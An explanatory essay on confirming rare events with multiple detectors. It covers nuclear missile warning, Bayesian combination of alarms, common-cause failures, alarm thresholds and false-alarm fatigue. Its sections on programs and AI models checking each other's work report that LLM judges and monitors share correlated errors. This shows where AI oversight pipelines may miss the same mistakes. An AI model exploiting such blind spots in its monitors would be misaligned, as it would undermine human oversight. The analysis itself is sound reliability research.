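Under the rule of dual phenomenology, two sensors that detect different physical effects must both indicate an attack before a warning counts as confirmed. Sunlit clouds can cause a false alarm on a missile warning satellite, and the Moon has caused one on a radar, but neither is likely to affect both sensors at once. Hart and Goldwater called the rule a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the American system. It can make false confirmations extremely rare if the two sensors' errors are independent.

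### How two alarms combine

One alarm from the detector described earlier, with 99% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1%, raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event only to about one in 1,000. Now suppose that a second detector with the same figures also raises an alarm. If the two are independent, the likelihood ratio of 990 applies twice:

(1 / 999,999) × 990 × 990 ≈ 0.98

The event is now about as likely as not. A single detector would need a false positive rate of about one in a million to reach the same probability.

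Bayes' rule gives the exact condition for multiplying the two ratios. Write A₁ and A₂ for the alarms and E for the event:

odds after = odds before × [P(A₁ | E) / P(A₁ | not E)] × [P(A₂ | E and A₁) / P(A₂ | not E and A₁)]

The last bracket equals the second detector's ordinary likelihood ratio if the first alarm does not change the chance of the second, both when the event is real and when it isn't. This condition is called conditional independence. The two alarms are still correlated overall, since a real attack should set off both detectors.

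In practice, the condition that matters is the one for harmless cases, that one detector's false alarm must not make the other's more likely. Dependence during real events can hardly change the result in the example, because the numerator of the last bracket must lie between about 0.99 and 1. Dependence in harmless cases can raise the denominator from 0.001 to as much as 1. If the second detector repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, its alarm multiplies the odds of an event by about 10 instead of 990, and the probability of an event after both alarms is only about 1%.

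Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the same dependence as a correlation. They studied pairs of AI models that judge whether claims are true, but their formula applies to any two detectors. If p₁ and p₂ are the false positive rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the chance that both are wrong about the same harmless case is

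p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, they both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time when they are not. Correlation between errors matters far more when errors are rare. Two detectors with false positive rates of one in 1,000 would both be wrong in one in a million cases if their errors were independent. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises this to 11 in a million.

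### Marsh's calculation

In her 1985 thesis, Marsh used dual phenomenology to estimate how often the American system might produce a false alarm convincing enough to start a war. She compared "launch-on-warning", under which the President might fire missiles after a warning from one type of sensor, with "launch-under-attack", under which the President would wait for a second type of sensor to confirm the attack. She described the second as current American policy. By her count, false alarms from one type of sensor occurred roughly once a year, so under launch-on-warning an accidental war could follow within a year if the President chose to retaliate.

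An accidental launch would then require two false alarms that overlap long enough for a launch order to be carried out. Marsh allowed 3 minutes for the order, leaving a 27-minute window in an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight.

1. The false alarm frequency, λ, is one a year, or one in 525,600 minutes.
2. If alarms arrive at random, the chance that another follows within k minutes is 1 − e^(−λk), which is very close to λk when λk is small.
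3. For 27 minutes this is 27 / 525,600, or about 0.000051.
4. With one false alarm a year, and this chance each time that a second one follows in time, the average wait is 525,600 / 27, or about 19,467 years.

For submarine missiles, which have a shorter flight, she used a window of 9 minutes and got about 58,400 years. She concluded that the United States would "probably never" launch by accident under this policy if the frequency of false alarms stayed the same.

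The result depends on several assumptions:

- False alarms arrive at a constant average rate, and one does not make another more likely.
- The false alarms of satellites and radars are independent.
- Only threat assessment conferences count as false alarms.
- The computers that process the data are highly reliable, and the communication lines stay intact.
- The country is at peace, and nobody commits sabotage.

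Some of her simplifications make the estimate more cautious. She counted any two false alarms in quick succession, even if they came from the same type of sensor or disagreed on where the missiles came from or would land. She therefore called 19,467 years a lower bound.

But it is a lower bound only if the other assumptions hold. The average wait for a double false alarm is inversely proportional to the square of the false alarm frequency, since a higher frequency brings more first alarms and makes a second more likely to follow each one. If every conference on a possible threat counts as a false alarm, as Sennott and Crissey assumed in the earlier study she criticised, there were about 143 a year, and the same formula gives a double false alarm about once a year. That estimate is unrealistic because officers resolved most of these cases easily, but it shows how much the result depends on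 the definition of a false alarm.

False alarms also come in clusters. A faulty chip produced false attack warnings on 3 June 1980 and again three and a half days later. If alarms arrived at random, averaging one a year, the chance of a second one so soon would be about 1%.

### Common-cause failure

The most important assumption is that the sensors err independently. A common-cause failure is one fault or circumstance that misleads several supposedly independent detectors at once. If there is one false alarm a year and 1% of false alarms have such a cause, a double false alarm will occur about once a century. Coincidences between unrelated errors add almost nothing to that rate, whether they occur once in 19,467 years or once in a million.

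| False alarms per year | Share with a common cause | Average wait for a double false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 19,467 years |
| 1 | 0.1% | About 950 years |
| 1 | 1% | About 100 years |
| 1 | 10% | About 10 years |
| 143 | None | About 1 year |

We can't tell from Marsh's six false alarms which row is right. Even if 10% of false alarms had a common cause, the chance that none of the six did would be over 50%.

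The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 show where a common cause might arise. In both incidents, the false data entered the computers and communications equipment downstream of the sensors. Satellites and radars rely on different physics, but at that stage their reports passed through the same machines. A simulated attack can imitate reports from both sensors at once, and a fault in the equipment that writes messages can produce reports of missiles that neither sensor detected. Officers recognised these errors because some sensor data also reached them by direct lines that bypassed the fault. A second sensor can therefore provide independent confirmation only if its data takes a separate path all the way to the display.

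Reliability engineers have long dealt with this problem in backup equipment. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the work, starting with a reactor safety study in 1975. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, divides a component's failure rate λ into (1 − β)λ for failures that affect it alone and βλ for failures with a common cause. *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a PTC software manual, explains that the model assumes a common cause disables every component in the group at once.

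Engineers usually apply the model to equipment that fails to work, but it describes false alarms equally well. In the example, one shared false alarm in 100 corresponds to a beta factor of 0.01. Under this model, adding a third or fourth sensor cannot bring the frequency of false confirmations below βλ. Lowering that limit requires a lower β or fewer false alarms overall. For two detectors with equal and very low false positive rates, β nearly equals the error correlation ρ, so sensors can be compared with computer programs and AI models.

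### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. In "N-version programming", several teams work separately from one specification, the computer runs all their programs, and the majority answer wins. Airbus had already used paired programs in the A310's flap controls when *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

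Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a kind of missile-warning program, which decided whether radar reflections came from a threat that called for launching an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

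Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared failures involved students from both universities. Several students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who never communicate can still make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for the shared failures.

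Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded to criticism it described as inaccurate. Knight and Leveson accepted that the method may still help, but argued that engineers can't calculate its reliability by assuming that the versions fail independently. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce shared failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require.

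In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used 23 AI models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common shared mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contained them.

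Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. The remaining failures were shared by at least two programs in a group, so a majority vote could not remove them. In a broader test of twelve models on 224 programming problems, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*).

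### AI models that make the same mistakes

Developers also use one AI model to check another's work, for instance when screening AI behaviour in stages. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

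Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges under the standard formula n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. On a set of safety-related comparisons, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, while the individual models averaged 71%.

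Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject items such as computer programs and solutions to math problems. Their statistical model assumes that a hidden score determines each vote, and they estimated the correlation between these scores. The median correlation was 1.00 for repeated answers from one model, so asking again added almost nothing, and about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. According to their formula, if each voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, even an unlimited number of voters would be wrong about 14% of the time.

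Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to choose a checker from another company or model family. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the models' internal states. Their models made many mistakes, so much of the overlap would have occurred by chance anyway, and a more accurate checker could help more than a less similar one. For a detector that makes very few errors, the same formula implies that nearly all the overlap comes from correlation, so a less similar checker could help more.

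Some studies are more encouraging. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of four models was unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. In *C2-Faith* (2026), three AI judges looking for flaws in written reasoning mostly missed different ones, so together they might catch over 98% of them. But that figure doesn't account for false alarms, and one of the judges wrongly flagged about 30% of sound reasoning. The panel's 3% rate of unanimous error on science questions is also far too high for a detector of one-in-a-million events. None of these studies measured how correlated errors are at the low error rates such a detector would need.

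### What confirmation costs

A rule that requires two detectors to agree misses every event that either one misses. The table compares four rules for detectors that each catch 90% of real events and have a false positive rate of one in 1,000, assuming that the detectors miss events and raise false alarms independently of one another.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
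|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 1,000 in a million |
| Either of two | 99% | About 2,000 in a million |
| Both of two | 81% | 1 in a million |
| At least two of three | 97% | About 3 in a million |

A third detector recovers most of the lost sensitivity, at the price of another sensor and a slightly higher false positive rate.

A system that requires two sensors to agree cannot confirm any attack while one of them is blind. In 2000 Russia's satellites were blind for at least seven hours a day, so for those hours they could not have confirmed anything the radars detected. An attack can also destroy the sensors that would confirm it. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could knock out much of the ground-based network before the intercontinental missiles arrived.

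False alarms are also harder to dismiss when the second sensor is blind. If one detector raises an alarm and a second one with 99% sensitivity detects nothing, the odds of a real event fall about a hundredfold. American officers relied on this kind of negative result in 1979 and 1980. A negative result from a blind sensor is no evidence, so the people on duty need to know whether the sensor is working.

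Confirmation also takes time. In Marsh's timeline, satellite data yield an assessment about 2.5 minutes after launch, but the radars may need another 3 to 7 minutes to detect the missile. If carrying out a launch order takes 3 minutes, the President has 17 to 21 minutes to decide after an intercontinental launch, but at most 3 minutes, and possibly none, after a submarine launch. If the order takes 6 minutes, which Marsh thought more realistic, the President has no time to decide in any submarine case. The attacker can lengthen the radars' delay by sending the missile on a lower path, or shorten the whole flight by firing closer to the coast.

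The commander of NORAD could report an attack without the second detection, but only with "low confidence". Marsh expected any President with peaceful intentions to wait for confirmation before retaliating. In her worst case for a submarine attack, confirmation would come nine and a half minutes after launch, half a minute too late for an order to retaliate to take effect.

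## Where to set the alarm threshold

With a higher threshold, a detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more real events. The best setting depends on how rare the event is, how much harm a false alarm does and how much harm a timely response would prevent. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals and psychologists later applied to diagnosis, combines these three quantities in one rule for setting the threshold.

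### The optimal threshold

Suppose that some evidence x has arrived, such as a sensor reading, and someone must decide whether to respond. Let C be the cost of responding when nothing is wrong. Let L be the loss that a response averts when the event is real, after subtracting what the response itself costs. Responding is worthwhile on average if

P(E | x) × L > P(not E | x) × C

The odds of a real event must therefore exceed C / L. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the odds before the evidence times the likelihood ratio, so the condition becomes

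P(x | E) / P(x | not E) > [P(not E) / P(E)] × (C / L)

P(E) is the prior, the probability of the event before the new evidence. To estimate it, people start from the base rate and adjust for anything else they already know, such as the state of relations between two countries.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. Their version includes the costs and benefits of all four outcomes, so C is the cost of a false alarm plus the benefit of correct silence, and L is the cost of a miss plus the benefit of a true alarm. People who can't estimate each of these need only estimate the ratio of C to L.

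For an event with a prior probability of one in a million, a likelihood ratio of 100 is enough to justify a response that averts a loss 10,000 times as large as the harm from a false alarm. The probability of the event is then still only 1 in 10,000, so the response will almost certainly turn out to be unnecessary. If the response does as much harm as the event would, the likelihood ratio has to reach a million, at which point the event is as likely as not. One alarm from the detector described earlier has a likelihood ratio of 990, which easily justifies the less harmful response, but even two independent alarms, with a combined ratio of 980,100, fall just short of justifying the more harmful one.

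The rule applies to the weakest evidence that sets off an alarm, not to the average alarm. Swets and his co-authors illustrate this with breast cancer. A strict threshold might catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women, while a lenient one catches 95% and wrongly flags 50%. The lenient threshold's alarms have an average likelihood ratio of 1.9, but the alarms it adds have a ratio of only 15/30, or 0.5. In a clinic where one woman in 20 has cancer, the lenient threshold would produce 38 more false alarms for each additional cancer it found, so it is better only if finding a cancer is worth that many false alarms.

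### Do catastrophes justify any number of false alarms?

People who fear a catastrophe sometimes argue that almost no number of false alarms is too many. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The catastrophe would do vastly more harm than a false alarm.
2. Responding to a real alarm would prevent most of that harm.
3. Each false alarm costs the same small amount, however many there are.
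4. People should choose the policy with the lowest expected loss.
5. The required likelihood ratio is proportional to C / L, so it falls towards zero as L grows, and people should respond even to very weak evidence.

This is often right when the precaution costs little. But even if all the premises hold, there is a limit to how many false alarms are worth accepting. If an event happens once in 1,000 years and a response averts 10,000 times the cost of a false alarm, a detector that never misses is worth having only if it raises fewer than ten false alarms a year. Treating the loss as infinite removes this limit, but it also makes the detector unnecessary. Once L / C exceeds the odds against the event, the required likelihood ratio drops below 1, the value that means no evidence, so people should take the precaution permanently without waiting for an alarm. Few people accept the argument in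 this form, since it would require precautions such as living permanently in a fallout shelter.

The weakest premise is usually that responding would prevent most of the harm. L measures the harm the response averts, not the harm the event causes, so even a war that would kill a hundred million people is no reason to tolerate false alarms if the response would save hardly anyone. False alarms also do more damage as they accumulate, because people stop responding to alarms. Some responses are so dangerous that acting on a single false alarm would be catastrophic.

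### Shelter, evacuation and retaliation

The table compares three responses, measuring losses in hours of life per person. The figures are illustrative assumptions, except those calculated from them. Someone who dies loses 40 years, or about 350,000 hours, and the prior is again one in a million.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Loss averted if the event is real | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
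| Taking shelter for an hour | 1 hour | 35,000 hours (10 more people in 100 survive) | About 29 |
| Evacuating for three days | 72 hours | 175,000 hours (50 more people in 100 survive) | About 410 |
| Evacuating, if it kills one person in 1,000 | 422 hours | 175,000 hours | About 2,400 |
| Nuclear retaliation | A nuclear war | At most a nuclear war | At least a million |

An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 990 justifies taking shelter. It justifies evacuation if nobody dies on the way, but not if crashes and moving hospital patients kill one evacuee in 1,000. Evacuation also takes far longer than a missile's flight, and people caught on the road might be worse off than people indoors, in which case L could be negative.

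Retaliation is different because launching missiles does not stop the ones already on their way. Launching could save a country's own missiles from destruction on the ground, and it might also destroy weapons the attacker has held back, an aim known as damage limitation. (The official leading the Pentagon's current nuclear strategy review wants to give that aim less emphasis, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).) If launching during a real attack would avert a tenth of the harm of a nuclear war, and launching by mistake would cause all of that harm, then launching is worthwhile only when an attack is at least 91% likely. With a prior of one in a million, reaching 91% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten million.

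The best argument for a lower threshold is deterrence. Barrett reports in *False Alarms, True Dangers* that some Russian analysts prefer being able to launch on warning because their forces might not survive a disarming first strike. An enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack, so the policy may lower the prior probability of an attack. But that benefit comes before any alarm, and launching on a false alarm gains nothing. The threat also deters only if the enemy believes it, and the surest way to make them believe it is to be prepared to launch.

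### Five missiles as evidence

Stanislav Petrov's reasoning in September 1983, that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, is a judgement about a likelihood ratio. Given that the satellites have raised an alarm, the ratio is

P(about five missiles on the display | real attack) / P(about five missiles on the display | false alarm)

Petrov's superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. Suppose that 1 in 100 real attacks would show as few missiles as he saw, but half of all false alarms would. The likelihood ratio is then 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the low missile count divides the odds of an attack by 50. If the probability of an attack was 1 in 1,000 based on the satellite alarm alone, the low count would reduce it to about 1 in 50,000.

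According to Physics Today, Petrov also distrusted the satellites, which were new, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. But a radar that shows no missiles is evidence against an attack only after any missiles would have risen above its horizon. Petrov described his decision as partly an educated guess.

The guess could have been wrong, because Petrov's expectation of a massive attack came from briefings and nobody had ever seen a real one. If half of all real attacks began with a handful of missiles, the ratio would be 1 and the count would not have helped him distinguish an attack from a false alarm. In 1995 Russian officials took a single rocket seriously, apparently because they feared an electromagnetic pulse attack. The satellites also reported Petrov's missiles one after another, so the first five could have been the start of a much larger attack.

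The inference also does not protect against a false alarm that shows many missiles. The American displays of 1979 and 1980 showed hundreds or thousands, and an officer who went by the number alone would have found them more convincing than Petrov's five. The inference does not apply to other adversaries either. The Atlantic Council's *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (2026) forecasts that the risk of a limited nuclear attack by North Korea will increase over the coming decade, so an officer watching North Korea should not treat a small number of missiles as evidence of a false alarm.

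### When a crisis raises the prior

The probability at which a response becomes worthwhile depends only on C and L, but the evidence needed to reach it also depends on the prior, so the alarm threshold should fall when the prior rises. If a crisis raises the prior from one in a million to one in 1,000, the likelihood ratio needed to justify a response as bad as the event falls from a million to about 1,000. A warning centre that kept its peacetime threshold during the crisis would require too much evidence of an attack before raising the alarm.

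*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites Bruce Blair, a critic of American launch policy, on roughly how the United States decided whether it was under attack. Blair wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning intelligence that the enemy might be about to start a war. If any two of the three were positive, NORAD could report an attack with high confidence. In a severe crisis the intelligence was already positive, so one sensor was enough.

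A rough calculation suggests that these weights were not absurd. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, estimates the risk that nuclear deterrence fails at about 1% a year, and recalls that President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Spreading the 1% evenly over a year, and one in three over the 13 days of the crisis, gives a prior for any ten minutes in each case. The detectors again have a likelihood ratio of 990.

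| Situation | Prior for a ten-minute period | Alarms | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 5.3 million | Two independent detectors | About 16% |
| Cuban missile crisis | 1 in 5,600 | One detector | About 15% |

On these figures, a crisis of that severity raises the probability that the attack is real about as much as a second detector does. But in both rows the attack is probably not real, and the true probabilities would be even lower, because both estimates include events other than surprise missile attacks.

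The larger problem is that a crisis can make false alarms more likely. According to Blair, NORAD worried so much about sabotage that in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a positive sign of attack. Under the two-out-of-three rule, a crisis and a broken radar could have produced a high-confidence report of an attack without any sensor detecting a missile.

A crisis can also reduce the time to decide, because leaders who fear losing their missiles or communications may feel unable to wait for confirmation. They may then prefer launch on warning, which requires only one type of sensor, over launch under attack, which requires two. The online appendix by Barrett and colleagues gives the most likely time left for a decision under each policy.

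| Country warned and type of missile | Launch on warning | Launch under attack |
|---|---|---|
| United States, intercontinental | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| United States, submarine-launched | 3 minutes | None |
| Russia, intercontinental | 16 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Russia, submarine-launched | None | None |

Launch on warning gains about five minutes against an intercontinental attack, but it means acting without the second sensor's evidence. If that sensor were an independent detector like the one above, its confirmation would multiply the odds of a real attack by 990. Five minutes would have to be extremely valuable to justify giving up that evidence.

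Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries use launch under attack in calm periods and launch on warning in crises, but acknowledge that the real policies are uncertain, perhaps deliberately so. Blair thought that both countries' systems were geared to launch on warning and described the process as "going to war by checklist". Lewis (2007), in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, shared Blair's worry about how commanders would perform under stress, but pointed out that American policy was not to rely on launch on warning. The President does keep the option of launching under attack, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Only the President can order a launch, as Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons*, so the threshold ultimately depends on what one person decides in the minutes available.

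### Estimating the risk of launching on a false alarm

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how often such a decision would go wrong. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Here the outcome is that American or Russian leaders launch missiles because they wrongly believe the other country has attacked. A false alarm must be serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers must raise it to a missile attack conference, and the leader must decide to launch:

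launches per year = serious false alarms per year × P(missile attack conference) × P(launch)

They made this calculation separately for calm periods and crises and added the results. They also allowed for nuclear terrorism that looks like a missile attack, which made little difference.

In a crisis, a lesser alarm also counts as serious if officers can't resolve it in time. If they have w minutes to decide and take an average of y minutes to resolve an alarm, the share still unresolved is e^(−w/y). Barrett and colleagues took 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of y. At that value, officers would fail to resolve only 0.3% of these alarms if they had 20 minutes to decide, but 40% if they had 3.25 minutes, the best guess for a submarine attack on the United States under launch on warning.

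They tried two assumptions for calm periods. "Danger Calm" allows some chance that leaders would believe a false alarm even when relations are good. "Safe Calm" treats a mistaken launch in calm periods as essentially impossible, so all the risk comes from crises.

| Yearly probability of a mistaken launch | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

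Crises account for about half the risk under Danger Calm, even though the model's inputs imply only about 14 hours of crisis in an average year.

The upper end of the range is 350 times the lower end under Danger Calm and 5,000 times under Safe Calm. Even these ranges depend on inputs that are close to guesses. Nobody knows how likely a leader is to launch after a convincing false alarm. For crises, Barrett and colleagues therefore treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, which gives an average of 50%. For calm periods, they counted one relevant case, the Russian alarm of 1995, which lowers the average to 33%. Both averages are mainly a result of the lack of data. If the true figure were 1%, the estimated risk would be 30 to 50 times lower.

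They estimated the chance of a missile attack conference in a similar way, from the number of serious false alarms that never led to one. If they assume fewer past false alarms, they have fewer harmless cases to count, so the estimated chance that the next false alarm will escalate goes up. Halving the assumed number of false alarms therefore cuts the estimated risk by less than half.

Barrett and colleagues applied American false alarm counts from 1977 to 1983 to both countries and to the decades since, because NORAD stopped publishing such figures in the mid-1980s. They based the frequency of crises mostly on the Cold War and thought it was probably too high, but they also left out many ways in which the system could fail. Hellman's similar figure of about 1% a year provides little confirmation, since it covers every route to nuclear war and they used his estimate of how often crises occur.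 The historical record is also a weak check, because by their calculation 37 years without a mistaken launch rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above 8%. They advised readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to the specific values.

### Graded responses

Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three thresholds for graded actions, so that an alarm does not force a choice between doing everything and doing nothing. Doctors do something similar when they follow a suspicious mammogram with further imaging or an earlier check-up instead of immediate surgery. The same rule sets each threshold, using the benefits and drawbacks of that action alone, so weak evidence is enough for a telephone call but not for an irreversible step, which requires near certainty.

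Early steps are valuable mainly because they give people time to gather more evidence. Statisticians formalise this in the sequential test, which has an upper and a lower threshold. People act if the evidence rises above the upper threshold, dismiss the alarm if it falls below the lower one, and keep collecting data while it stays in between. In missile warning they can't collect data for long, because they have to decide before the missile would arrive.

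The American conferences and alerts of 1980 were a system of this kind. During the false alarm of 3 June, the President's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off and then stopped there on the orders of a senior watch officer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* accepts that sending the bomber crews to their aircraft was arguably reversible and not escalatory in itself, but it is much more critical of the decision to send them again on 6 June. It attributes this decision to the designers' assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, which came to dominate the checklists. In effect, the designers had built in a high prior probability of attack, and the officers on duty had no procedure for lowering it.

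The main objection to graded responses is that the other side may see them and respond in kind. Journalists asked the Pentagon about this chain reaction in 1980, and NICAP's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* describes it as one way a war could start. Even a reversible step gives the other country evidence of an attack. If that country then puts its own forces on alert, the first will detect real military activity that seems to confirm the original false alarm. This activity looks like independent evidence, but the false alarm caused it. Even starting a bomber's engines therefore carries a risk of escalation, which is highest in a crisis, when each side watches the other most closely.

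Some precautions avoid this problem because they make an attack look less likely. Barrett and colleagues estimated the effect of keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which would give both sides more time to decide. Under Danger Calm, the median yearly risk fell from 0.9% to 0.5% if one country did this credibly, and to 0.3% if both did. They also modelled Pavel Podvig's proposal that each country secretly take its forces off alert part of the time. If both did so half the time, the risk fell by about half. The timing must be secret because an enemy who knew it could attack while the forces were off alert.

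## How people respond to alarms that are usually false

A detector's threshold determines when it raises an alarm, but in most warning systems a person then decides whether to believe the alarm. That person can correct the detector's mistakes or add new ones. People make at least four kinds of mistakes with rare events, and writers often treat them as one problem.

| Effect | What brings it on | Typical error |
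|---|---|---|
| Cry-wolf effect | Many past warnings were false | Ignoring a real warning |
| Alarm fatigue | Too many alarms of any kind | Answering late or not at all |
| Low-prevalence effect | Real targets seldom appear | Examining a real target and reporting nothing |
| Automation bias | Trust in an automated verdict | Accepting a false alarm, or overlooking what the machine missed |

The four effects can occur separately. A missile warning crew that sees one serious false alarm a year doesn't get enough alarms to tire it, but every alarm in its records was false. Nurses on a hospital ward can experience all four effects in one shift.

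### The cry-wolf effect

Tornado warnings in the United States are a good test of the cry-wolf effect because about three-quarters of them are false and real tornadoes leave a record of deaths and injuries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different shares of false warnings, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher, and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, where that share was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. They also concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by accepting more missed tornadoes to avoid false alarms, which, if correct, means its warning threshold was already close to the best setting.

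The study counted casualties but did not record whether anyone ignored a warning. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of about 4,000 adults in the southeastern states, which asked people directly whether they had taken protective action. On average, about 88% of warnings in the respondents' counties had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. But respondents' impressions of how often false alarms occurred were unrelated to the actual rates, and neither the actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether they had taken protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

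Other surveys have had different results. According to Lim and colleagues, Trainor and colleagues (2015) also found that people did not know their county's true share of false warnings, but that share did predict whether they acted. Surveys depend on people remembering what they did, and they leave out anyone the tornado killed, so the casualty figures deserve more weight. Those figures suggest a moderate effect where about one warning in four is real. It isn't safe to extend that estimate to a system in which one alarm in 1,000 is real.

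Laboratory experiments give some reason to expect worse. In work by Bliss and colleagues (1995), people responded to alarms roughly in proportion to how probable they thought the danger was. If a crew did this with alarms that are real once in 1,000 times, it would respond to one alarm in 1,000 and ignore 99.9% of the real ones. This policy conflicts with the rule for setting thresholds, under which people should respond to either all or none of the alarms that carry the same evidence and the same stakes.

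### Alarm fatigue

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, of which 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 true episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were too short to need treatment.

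*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) reports on 210 hours of video of 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital. The researchers timed how long a nurse outside the room took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm, and counted how many of that patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

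| Unneeded alarms in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The times come from a statistical model that did not adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. The study also can't separate fatigue from a cry-wolf effect, because the earlier alarms were both numerous and unneeded.

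A larger study by the same group covered 100 children, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms called for action, about one in 235, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. Nurses typically took many minutes to respond to alarms, but they answered those 50 in under a minute on average, as Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* explains. They apparently judged which alarms mattered from the type of alarm, their knowledge of the patient and whether a relative was at the bedside. Much of the delay therefore came from nurses sensibly putting the important alarms first. Fatigue probably caused some of it too, since HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times grew by 15% with every hour of a shift.

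### The low-prevalence effect

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even when no alarm is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for targets in images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

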